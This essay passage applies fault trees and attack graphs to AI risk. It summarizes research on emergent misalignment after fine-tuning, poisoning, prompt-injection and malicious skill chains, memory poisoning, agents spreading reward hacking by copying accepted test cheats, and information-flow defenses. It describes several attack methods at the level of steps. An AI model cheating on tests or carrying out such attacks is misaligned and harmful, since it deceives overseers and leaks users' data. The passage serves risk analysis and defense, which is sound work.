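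Adee and colleagues tried this on laser-scanner data from a test car, mostly recorded on European highways. The experts began with weather, road condition, lighting, reflections, and objects partly hidden or cut off. They examined 62 scenes with surprising misses and saw a possible new condition in 33. Heavy traffic was a good candidate, because including it cut the number of surprising scenes by about a quarter. They rejected another candidate, whether the other vehicle was moving or parked, because including it raised the number by 29 percent. They could not decide whether city driving mattered, because only 863 of about 200,000 data points came from cities.

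The search finds conditions that occur in the recordings and that an expert can recognize. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram might remain incomplete even after many rounds. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) instead generates simulated layouts that make a navigation system violate its safety limits. It builds them from named features such as clutter and narrow passages, so it can discover a bad combination of features more easily than a new feature. Wan (2025) writes in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* that no mature method yet exists for systematically identifying triggering conditions. In Gansch and Adee's terms, these methods turn some missing conditions into known gaps, but the analyst never learns how many are still missing.

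### Faults that start in training

An engineer might anticipate glare and fog, but some faults in language models come from training data that seems unrelated to the harm. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further on a small set of examples for a particular purpose. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

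Most studies have measured the effect by asking models a few open questions, often the same eight, and having a language model judge the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and excluded test items from the same field as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also fine-tuned the models on good answers to the same prompts, and the resulting models showed almost no misbehavior of this kind.

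The shift is the increase in a model's rate of misbehavior after fine-tuning, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model misbehaved in 20 percent of cases before fine-tuning and 60 percent afterward, the shift is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Averaged over all datasets and behaviors, the shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral-3-14B's shift may partly reflect lost competence, because its scores on ability tests also fell by nearly seven percentage points. The fine-tuning method reached less of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, which may explain its low shift.

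The usual eight questions missed some of the damage. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on these questions, but discrimination shifted by 0.18. Fine-tuning on a set of wrong mathematical answers also produced a rate of 0.00, but deception shifted by 0.31.

Other work suggests the finding is real but fragile. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. They also found that models' apparently rapid return to good behavior after a little corrective training largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, and they could partly predict the pattern from the model's internal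 activity before fine-tuning.

A fault tree for an office assistant might have one branch for dangerous advice and another for deception. Training the assistant on flawed coding examples could raise the probability of both, so the flawed examples belong in the tree as a repeated leaf, like a power supply shared by two processors. Nobody had a reason to include this leaf before researchers discovered the effect. The size of the effect varies so much between models and behaviors that a developer cannot rely on an estimate from someone else's experiment.

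Training can also break the assumption that trees are monotone. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data to poisoned training data can strengthen a hidden fault that the poisoned data alone barely produce. If the analyst lists "poisoned data present" and "clean data missing" as two failures, the hidden fault appears when only the first occurs, and the second prevents it.

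A NOT gate can represent this. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's tree already has negated conditions. One branch requires a dangerous number of missed frames together with a speed estimate that is not too low. They drop the negated part from the calculation because it is almost always true, which slightly overstates the risk. Doing the same for the training data would also be safe, because the tree would then count any poisoned data as dangerous. The greater risk is that an analyst who tests the poisoned data alone and sees no effect may never add it to the tree.

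### Can a whole model be a leaf?

An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that modern neural networks do not divide into smaller working parts in this way, despite the efforts of researchers who study their internals. Developers also keep changing the networks through fine-tuning and new releases. They compare the problem to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation, and say that analysts face a "time-varying failure surface" instead of fixed failure rates for each component. They still use probabilistic risk assessment, in an adapted form.

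The claim about parts is probably right, but it matters less for fault trees than it seems to, because a tree does not have to model a component's internals. Analysts give a relay a failure rate without dividing it into coils and contacts, and they can do the same with a network. The system around the network also has parts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists typical failures of data, models, tools and human procedures, with causes, warning signs and controls for each.

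Pai works through the example of an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi toward a "No Entry" sign, using a neural network to look for the sign in camera images. Pai makes the network's insufficient performance a leaf of the fault tree and acknowledges that this departs from normal practice. The leaf event may occur in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability 0.1, and the misses are independent, it misses seven or more with probability about 0.00005, well below the limit. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image.

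The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent, because successive images of one sign share the same light and weather. Suppose glare affects one taxi operation in ten, and the network misses the sign in 55 percent of images in glare and 5 percent otherwise. The average miss rate is still 0.1. But in glare the network misses seven or more of the 12 images slightly more than half the time, so the system fails to confirm the sign in about 5 percent of all operations, more than 260 times the budget. A tree with glare as a leaf, and a separate miss rate for each condition, would give the right figure. The network can therefore be a leaf, provided the analyst has found the conditions that matter.

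Changes over time are a more serious difficulty. Pai's network stops learning before anyone installs it, so it is not analogous to a control system that rewrites itself. A model that its developer fine-tunes every month is closer to one. Domingues and colleagues' results give no reason to expect a rate measured before fine-tuning to hold afterward, even for behavior unrelated to the new training data. The company would have to measure the rates at the leaves again after each update, as an aircraft maker would after a redesign, but far more often and with less idea of what might have changed.

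A fault tree can give the wrong probability when one model fills several places in it. If the email assistant and its filter run on the same fine-tuned model, they may have the same blind spots. In the worst case, the filter misses every message that the assistant would follow and so adds no protection. The attack branch then has probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, not the 0.006 calculated by treating the failures as independent, even though every leaf probability is correct.

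## Can the actions of a language-model agent be listed as leaves?

A relay can stick open, stick shut or close late. A language-model agent has no such short list of failures, because it works in a loop. The model reads everything so far, picks a tool and writes the tool's inputs. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which picks the next tool. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, contrast this with a model that only answers questions, where many failures end with the text unless a person or a program acts on it. An agent's error can change a file that the agent reads later, affecting decisions many steps afterward.

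The agent also chooses the order of its steps as it works. It may write and run programs and keep notes from one task to the next, and any text it reads can influence what it does.

### Ten trillion sequences

Suppose the email assistant has 20 tools and a task takes ten steps. There are 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, possible sequences of tools. Realistic tasks are about this size. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 test tasks for agents, and the shopping tasks among them offer 39 tools and take nine steps on average, which allows about 2 × 10¹⁴ sequences. These figures ignore what the agent writes into each tool. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, define an agent's possible behavior as the set of all finite sequences

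((*t*₁, *α*₁), (*t*₂, *α*₂), …, (*t*_L, *α*_L))

where each *t* is a tool and each *α* is the input the agent gives it. If an input can be a text of any length, this set is infinite.

A small tree can cover a very large number of action sequences. Suppose one of the 20 tools opens confidential files and another sends mail outside the company. A ten-step sequence can leak data only if it uses the first tool and later the second. Of the 20¹⁰ possible sequences, 19¹⁰ never open a confidential file, and another 10 × 19⁹ open one but never send mail outside afterward. The remaining 880 billion or so can leak data, and one ordered AND gate with two leaves covers them all.

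This works because the analyst knows which effects matter and which tools produce them. If the assistant also gets a tool that runs programs it writes itself, the list of tools grows only from 20 to 21. But a program can open files, contact other computers or start further programs, and the analyst cannot tell which from the tool's name. The leaf "the assistant runs a program" would be true nearly every day, and the analyst could learn almost nothing about harm from it. Abstraction can reduce a huge number of actions to a few leaves only when the analyst knows what kinds of action are possible.

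### Harm from combined steps

Many agents use skills, packages of written instructions for particular kinds of work, which people often download from public collections. In *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether malicious skills could do harm together. One skill leads the agent to leave a misleading note about its progress, and a later skill relies on that note, so the agent does something the user did not want, such as deleting an original file or sending data outside. This happened in 512 of 690 attempts (74.2 percent) across six models. With GPT-5.4, the rate was 84.3 percent when the workflow was split across skills and 17.4 percent when it was merged into one. The agent still did its proper task about as well as usual, so a user who looked only at the results would have noticed little.

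An AND gate can represent such a chain, but the analyst has to know which chains to draw. Fifty skills form 2,450 ordered pairs and 117,600 ordered triples. Testing each skill alone doesn't give the probabilities of the chains, because the danger comes from what one skill leaves behind for the next. The measured rates apply to a well-prepared attacker who knew the topic of the task, revised each chain after trial runs and had already delivered the skills to the agent.

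Dong and colleagues also prove that the agent cannot solve the problem by reading the note more carefully. Suppose the note looks the same whether the user permitted an action or forbade it, and the agent goes ahead with probability *f* when it sees the note. It then wrongly acts in a share *f* of the forbidden cases and wrongly refuses in a share 1 − *f* of the permitted ones, so the two error rates always add up to 1. More generally,

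wrong approvals + wrong refusals ≥ 1 − TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the notes differ between the two cases, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. The agent has to go back to the user's original request. When Dong and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to do that, the attack rate fell only to 59.1 percent, and the share of checks passed on harmless tasks fell from 86.7 to 56.3 percent.

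### Influence that waits in memory

Xu and colleagues stored a harmful preference about tools in an agent's long-term memory, cleared the conversation and then gave the agent ordinary tasks. They tested three models with tools from two common programming kits, and offered the agent a safe and a risky version of each tool. Without the harmful entry, the agents never broke the rules on tools. With it, they used a forbidden tool in more than 90 percent of trials and used tools in a forbidden order in 53 to 69 percent, depending on the model and the kit. These rates apply once the entry is in memory, and don't measure how often an attacker manages to store one.

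The tree for the email assistant covers one fixed period of use, say a week, and its attack branch has probability 0.006. Suppose each successful attack leaves an entry in the assistant's memory and nobody removes it. After *n* weeks, the memory contains at least one of these entries with probability 1 − 0.994ⁿ, which is 0.06 after ten weeks and 0.27 after a year. An analyst who assumed that the assistant starts each week without entries from earlier attacks would still give the attack branch a probability of 0.006.

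A backup pump can fail without anyone noticing, so engineers give it a leaf whose probability grows with the time since the last inspection. The analyst can add a similar leaf, "memory contains planted instructions", and the company can reset its probability by wiping the memory. Memory is harder to inspect than a pump, because a harmful entry may look like an ordinary preference and have no effect until a particular task triggers it. A test shows at once whether a pump starts.

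### Loops

A branch of a tree cannot lead back to itself, but agents often repeat their actions. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for places where an agent could go on calling models or tools without an effective limit. Their scanner flagged 74, and they confirmed 68 of these in 47 projects. That is fewer than 1 percent of the projects searched, although the scanner can find only loops that are visible in the code. In one example, the program keeps calling the model until the model stops asking for web searches. Hou and colleagues do not count this as a limit, because the model's own output decides whether the loop ends.

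Dong and colleagues give a formula for what such repetition costs. In its simplest form, each pass costs *c* and the agent goes back for another pass with probability *q*. The expected total is

*c* + *qc* + *q*²*c* + … = *c* / (1 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.5, the cost doubles, and if *q* is 0.97, it rises 33-fold. When Dong and colleagues built skills that sent the agent back to do more work, the agent used 2.2 to 36 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as normal, depending on the model.

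An analyst drawing this loop as a tree would have to copy the same branch endlessly. Limiting the loop to ten passes solves the problem, because the tree then needs only ten copies and the cost cannot exceed 10*c*, whatever *q* is. None of the 68 confirmed cases had an effective limit of this kind, although the common agent-building kits offer one. Loops are therefore the easiest of these problems to fix, but fixing them requires changing the agent rather than the tree.

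### Which leaf failed?

A team of agents can fail in a way that none of them would alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent that made the faulty test pass had therefore cheated.

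Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The agents had written those records themselves, and part of the gap may arise because some problems are easier to cheat on, so Vaid also planted records with a chosen number of cheats. One accepted cheat, compared with none, raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1. The 44 percent rate with no cheat in view probably comes from these teams' instructions, which mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In a separate experiment, that sentence alone raised cheating from 4 to 30 of 68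 agents.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbors, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The overall share of agents that cheated was 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat. Three rounds later it was 30 percent, or 12 percent if honest agents posted warnings.

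It is hard to say which leaf "failed" here. The wrong value in the test is a fault in the ordinary sense, but on its own it led few agents to cheat. The "accepted" label was correct under its own rule, since the code passed the visible tests. The agents that copied the cheat were unmodified models with the same instructions against cheating. In driving-safety terms, they had a functional insufficiency, and a teammate's accepted cheat was the triggering condition. "Agent cheats" can still be a leaf, but its probability depends on what the other agents have done.

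Suppose a company has four agents solve the same problem in turn, so that each can check the previous one's work. If the analyst assumes that each agent cheats independently at the lone-agent rate of 0.07, the probability that all four cheat is 0.07⁴, or about 0.00002. If the first agent's cheat is instead recorded as accepted and each later agent copies it with probability 0.94, the probability is 0.07 × 0.94³, or about 0.06, roughly 2,400 times higher.

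An analyst who knows about the effect can draw the accepted cheat as a repeated leaf that feeds all the later agents. Rejecting cheats would not remove that leaf. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved 1 cheat in 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats still cheated. The size of the effect depends on the model: Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All of the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results therefore do not show how often such a chain starts in real use.

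### How stable are the lists of attacks?

An analyst who cannot list an agent's actions might list the known types of attack instead. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources published up to July 2026 and found 284 distinct attacks. They did not count a new wording or a new target model as a new attack. They put each attack in exactly one of eight classes, which include prompt injection, memory poisoning, malicious skills and attacks that pass from agent to agent. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and labelled each threat by the part of the system it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested it. A threat can have several labels of each kind. Because the two surveys classify attacks differently, analysts who started from different surveys would draw different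 trees.

The broad classes seem fairly stable. For example, the skill chains of Dong and colleagues appeared after the July cutoff but fit the existing class for malicious skills. The 284 specific attacks will probably become outdated much sooner.

The lists are also incomplete. Truong-Le and colleagues excluded ordinary model errors, so a tree built from their classes would have no leaf for an agent that cheats or repeats itself endlessly when nobody is attacking it.

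There is also little evidence for assigning probabilities to the leaves. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 stated links between a safeguard and an attack, but researchers had directly tested only 278 of them. Baek and colleagues closely examined 22 studies that had published their code or data. Most of these tested single agents, and few covered long-lasting threats or complex groups of agents. Baek and colleagues caution that this describes their selection of studies, not the whole field.

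### Listing effects instead of actions

The analyst can answer the critics better by listing the effects an agent could have on the world than by listing more attacks. Engineers can then restrict the agent's permissions so that no other effect is possible, and it won't matter which of the ten trillion sequences the agent follows. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. Their strictest design limits the agent to a fixed menu of actions. For example, a customer service agent might only be able to fetch a link to the last order or direct the customer to the password or payment settings. An analyst can quickly list all the leaves for such an agent.

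*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to an agent much like the email assistant. In its system, FIDES, ordinary software labels every piece of data, and the agent's conversation takes on the labels of whatever it contains. When the agent reads an email from outside, the conversation becomes untrusted, and from then on the software refuses any call that would send mail to an outside address, regardless of the email's wording.

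Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, from the agent-security company Archestra, write such labels as a pair (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of people allowed to see the data and *t* is how far the source can be trusted. Combining two pieces of data gives

(*R* ∩ *R*′, min(*t*, *t*′))

so that only people allowed to see both may see the result, and the result is as untrusted as its worse source. If Ann, Bo and Cy may see one file and Bo, Cy and Dee another, a summary of both may go only to Bo and Cy. Tracking which inputs shaped a model's output remains difficult, according to *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), so strict designs assume that all of them did.

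With three people and two levels of trust, there are 2³ × 2 = 16 possible labels. If the software uses only the label to decide on each call, an analyst can check all 20 tools against all 16 labels. That is 320 cases instead of 10¹³ sequences.

In the email tree, the restriction becomes one more leaf under the AND gate of the attack branch: "the software lets the message out anyway". Suppose a programming mistake makes this happen with probability 0.01. The probability of the attack branch then falls from 0.006 to 0.00006. The benefit is greater against an adaptive attacker who gets past the filter and the model 65 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. The branch then has probability 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.01, or about 0.002, instead of 0.195. This assumes that the attacker does not look for the programming mistake, but the estimate still depends much less on how easily text can mislead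 the model.

### What the restrictions cost

Costa and colleagues tested their rules on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging program Slack. One type of attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. They counted no genuine successes when the rules were switched on. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

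| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers some of the lost usefulness by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. A second model, which cannot use tools, reads the text and stores its answer without showing it to the first model. If the first model needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, the second can be limited to answering yes or no, which leaves little room for a planted instruction. FIDES also does better with a better model, completing 68 percent of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41 percent with GPT-4o.

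Most AgentDojo tasks let the agent plan all its steps in advance. Li and colleagues argue that this makes restrictive defenses look better than they are. By their count, only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Every AgentDyn task requires such a change and includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. The next table gives the percentage of AgentDyn tasks completed when there is no attack. Progent adjusts which tools the agent may use, DRIFT makes a plan first and checks departures from it, and CaMeL has the model write a fixed program before it reads any outside data.

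| Model | No defense | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7 | 15.0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7 | 16.7 | 28.3 | 0 |

With no defense, the standard attack in AgentDyn succeeded only 5.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and 0.9 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the restrictions had little to prevent. The test understates their value because its attacks are weak against the newest models, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and adaptive attackers do far better in other tests. Li and colleagues also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which removed a common way of getting past a block.

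Newer designs try to preserve more of the agent's usefulness. In the system of Kravchenko and colleagues, the agent can open a temporary copy of its conversation, read the untrusted text there and bring back only an answer from a fixed list, so that the main conversation stays trusted. The agent completed between 64.2 and 91 percent of its tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If the runs were independent, the true success rate of those attacks is below about 0.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. *ATrust* (2026) describes a boundary that widens during a task to include information the task needs, and reports the best overall balance of security and usefulness in seven of ten test settings. Widening the boundary adds a leaf for the analyst to estimate, because the system may let in something it should have kept out.

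### What a permitted message can contain

Restrictions of this kind depend on someone writing the right rules, and agents often discover what they need only while working. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes deriving suitable rules and adapting them safely during a run as an open problem. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that their system will find a permitted way around a block whenever one exists, but the proof again holds only for the model of the company that someone has written down. If an administrator has given more people access to a folder and the model does not include this change, the proof does not cover the new access.

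Information can also leak through the software around the security checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes such a leak in CaMeL, where that software automatically retries after a block. Whether a block occurred can reveal one yes-or-no fact about secret data, and repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret piece by piece. The paper also presents an agent built on rules with computer-checked proofs. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The proofs cover only how information flows through the agent, so they do not guarantee that nothing bad will happen.

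A rule about who may receive a message cannot ensure that the message is true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to email the day's schedule to the user's boss. If the assistant fixes its plan before it opens the calendar, text planted there cannot make it write to anyone else, but it can change what the email says. Costa and colleagues accept this risk in FIDES, which lets untrusted text into the body of a message as long as that text does not choose the recipient. Accepting the risk also affects how they counted successful attacks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three against FIDES with the rules on, but Costa and colleagues judged that none was genuine. One of their grounds for dismissing such cases was that the attack had only altered some text.

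Any such rule would also allow the cheating that Vaid observed, because the agents had permission to write and submit code. In the email tree, the restriction can nearly close the branch in which an attacker gets confidential data out. But if a planted sentence makes the assistant falsely tell a manager that an invoice has been approved, no data leaks and the tree's top event does not occur. The company needs a second tree for this attack, with "an employee acts on a false message" at its root. One of its leaves would be "a permitted message contains a false statement", and the company can estimate that leaf's probability only by testing the model.

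## Do attack graphs remove the limits of trees or move them?

Unlike an attack tree, which breaks a goal into parts, an attack graph shows where an attacker can go. Its nodes are states of the system, or conditions such as "the attacker controls the mail server", and its arrows are actions that lead from one node to another. Every path from the starting point to the goal is an attack. Several paths can share a step, the graph may contain loops, and software can generate it from a description of the system and a list of known weaknesses.

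### From whiteboards to software

*A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) proposed searching an attack graph for attacks that are likely to succeed or take little effort. At the time, security teams drew attack graphs by hand, sometimes on floor-to-ceiling whiteboards, according to *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing). Sheyner, Haines and colleagues automated this work in a 2002 paper, reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004).

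The method describes a network as a set of facts, such as which services each machine runs and which machines can connect. Each attack has preconditions and effects. For example, an attack on a machine's remote-login service requires that the machine run the service and that the attacker can reach it, and the attack gives the attacker full control of the machine. A model checker, a program that searches every state a system can get into, then keeps the states from which the attacker can reach the goal.

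In their example, an intruder outside a firewall wants full control of a database machine without setting off an alarm. The network had 101 reachable states with two target machines and four kinds of attack. Adding two more machines, four more kinds of attack and some extra weaknesses raised the number of reachable states to 6,190. The graph for this larger network had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 arrows, and took two hours to build on a computer of the time.

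Such graphs grow quickly because each node describes the whole network. If an attacker may or may not control each of 30 machines, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion. Kordy and colleagues consider avoiding this rapid growth a major advantage of trees and other diagrams without cycles.

Later tools shrank the graph by making each node a single condition, so that 30 machines need only 30 nodes for "the attacker controls this machine". The best known is MulVAL (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005), which takes facts from vulnerability scanners and public databases of flaws and combines them with general rules. One rule is that an attacker can run code on a machine if a program there has a flaw that gives remote attackers control and the attacker can reach that program over the network. Once the scanners have collected the facts, the analysis takes seconds for thousands of machines.

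Each rule's requirements form an AND gate, and rules with the same conclusion form an OR gate. A graph of conditions therefore has the same logic as an attack tree, but each condition appears only once, even if many routes pass through it.

### Six actions and four routes

Suppose an attacker at S wants to reach T through machine A or machine B, and can cross between A and B in either direction. The graph has six actions: S→A, S→B, A→B, B→A, A→T and B→T. The attacker has four routes: S-A-T, S-B-T, S-A-B-T and S-B-A-T. A tree with one AND gate for each route has ten leaves, because every action that leaves S or arrives at T belongs to two routes. The tree omits loops between A and B, which would gain the attacker nothing.

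Let each action work with probability 0.5, independently of the others. There are three cases:

- Both S→A and S→B work (probability 0.25). The attacker reaches T unless both final steps fail, so with probability 0.75.
- Only one of them works (probability 0.5). The attacker reaches T directly with probability 0.5, or after a failure by crossing over, with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Together this is 0.625.
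- Neither works (probability 0.25), and the attacker gets nowhere.

The chance of reaching T is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.50. An analyst who treats the tree's ten leaves as independent gets 1 − 0.75² × 0.875², or about 0.57. The size of the error depends on how the analyst draws the tree. If the analyst groups the routes by their last step, the tree has eight leaves and the same mistake gives 0.53. An analyst who handles repeated leaves correctly, for example with a binary decision diagram, gets 0.50 from either tree.

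So the graph has no logical advantage, but it is much smaller. If ten machines stand between S and T, and the attacker can move between any two of them, the graph has 110 actions, which combine into 9,864,100 routes from S to T. Software can also add a machine to the graph without anyone working out which routes pass through it.

Choosing defenses is the same problem in attack graphs and attack trees. Jha and colleagues look for the smallest set of actions the defender must block to make the goal unreachable. In a tree, this is the smallest set of leaves that includes at least one from every minimal cut set. In the example, the defender can block either both actions out of S or both actions into T. Jha and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete and give a fast method that finds a reasonably small set, though not always the smallest.

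### When the attacker loses ground

A graph of conditions is small because of the assumption, usually called monotonicity, that an attacker who gains a privilege never loses it. The software can therefore record each privilege once and ignore the order in which the attacker gained them. *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs* relies on this assumption to keep its graph's size to a low-order polynomial, whereas many earlier graphs grew exponentially.

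The assumption is false whenever an administrator resets a stolen password, a security team cleans an infected machine, or an attack crashes the service that the next step needs. In the database example, the attack on the remote-login service also stops it, but this doesn't hinder the intruder, who by then controls the machine.

Suppose instead that reaching T requires holding A and B at the same time, and that whenever an attacker breaks into one, the administrators notice and wipe the other. A graph of conditions shows T as reachable because the attacker can get A and can get B, whereas a graph of states shows it as unreachable because no state includes both machines. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* argues that tools that assume monotonicity cannot represent real situations, and presents a method that is more expressive than these tools and faster than model checking.

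The graph in this example overestimates the attacker, as do Lenin's models, which allow unlimited attempts. This errs on the side of caution, but it makes the graph useless for judging some defenses. A company can't use it to estimate how much it gains by evicting intruders quickly, because the model doesn't include eviction.

### Known steps in new combinations

Jha and colleagues prove that their graph contains every attack possible in the model. The software cannot miss a roundabout route such as S-B-A-T, which a person drawing a tree could easily overlook. But it will never add a seventh action to the model. The 2002 paper expressed the hope that a library of attack descriptions would grow faster than the set of known attacks, and that the search might discover unexpected attacks.

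Ou and colleagues wrote MulVAL's rules for kinds of attack rather than individual flaws, so a newly published flaw of a familiar kind enters the graph as soon as the scanner can recognize it. The tool can also compute what an attacker could do if a program had an undiscovered flaw. But a new kind of attack needs a new rule, and the first version had no rules for flaws that only leak or alter information. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) found 38 papers that had extended the tool, and their combined rules covered less than a quarter of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK.

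The best evidence of how this affects accuracy comes from *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015). Sommestad and Sandström set up networks for eight fictitious organizations, with 199 machines and scripted users who opened every attachment and clicked every link. They fed MulVAL the results of a commercial scanner. Two teams of security specialists then attacked the networks for two days using public tools.

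The teams broke into 29 percent of the machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise, which is a plain failure. They broke into fewer than a tenth of those it had classed as possible to compromise, which is unsurprising because attackers with two days cannot try everything. Sommestad and Sandström blame mainly the scanner and the way MulVAL interprets information about flaws, and see little reason to doubt the tool's reasoning when its input is correct. Their machines had more unpatched flaws than a typical company's, so the rates may differ elsewhere, but the cause should still apply because scanners miss flaws everywhere.

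### Counting missed frames

A state graph can include events that no attacker causes, such as the failed links and user mistakes that Jha and colleagues mention. It can therefore also describe a learned component, in one respect better than a tree can.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's driving tests suggest a simplified example, in which any run of 24 missed frames during an approach of 150 frames causes a crash. A tree needs one AND gate for each of the 127 frames where the run could start, which makes 3,048 leaves, though only 150 are different. A state graph needs 25 nodes, one for each count from 0 to 24 misses in a row. Each miss leads to the next node, and each detection leads back to 0. A graph of conditions could not track the count this way, because the count can go down.

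As with a tree, the analyst has to supply the probability of a miss and know which conditions change it. Adding a condition such as glare is easy because it only doubles the number of nodes, to 50.

Graphs of conditions have the same difficulty as trees in representing matters of degree. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) applies MulVAL to systems with learned components and represents an attack with a rule that has preconditions and a consequence. Under such a rule, the consequence follows whenever the preconditions hold, even if the attack works only one time in ten.

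### Graphs of agents

A state graph of a language-model agent would need an unlimited number of nodes, one for everything the agent might have read, because any of it can affect the next action. Researchers therefore use graphs of conditions and describe the agents from outside.

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extended MulVAL to applications in which several agents work together. The analyst enters which agents receive outside input, which pass messages to which, what model each runs on and which safeguards are missing. Gandhi and colleagues started a database to supply the weaknesses. At the time it had 44 records covering 37 versions of language models, taken from three papers and the team's own attacks.

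Gandhi and colleagues tested it on a trip planner and an automatic email responder, both running on GPT-4o-mini. In the email case, the attacker first sends a message that gets the mail-sorting agent to reveal its instructions. The attacker then sends a second message, disguised as an urgent work request, asking for a list of recent confidential emails. The agent that drafts replies looks them up and sends the list back. The graph contained each of these steps. But Gandhi and colleagues had written the rules to describe these attack scenarios, so the test shows that a graph can represent a known attack on agents, not that it would have predicted one.

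One of their rules can mislead because it treats an agent as open to prompt injection only if the agent has no input filter. Once the company installs a filter, the route disappears from the graph, even though adaptive attackers beat most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested. The database records success rates (64 percent for one attack), and a separate calculation uses them to rank routes, but only those that the rules have left in the graph.

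The graph stays small because it leaves out what the agents write to one another and what they do with their tools. It can represent loops in which agents pass work back and forth, which a tree can represent only by copying branches. But if an agent can run its own programs, the graph contains the same uninformative step as the tree, "the agent runs a program". State graphs of agents become practical when software restricts what the agents can do. For example, the 16 possible data labels in the small company modeled on Kravchenko and colleagues' system can be the nodes of a state graph whose arrows are tool calls.

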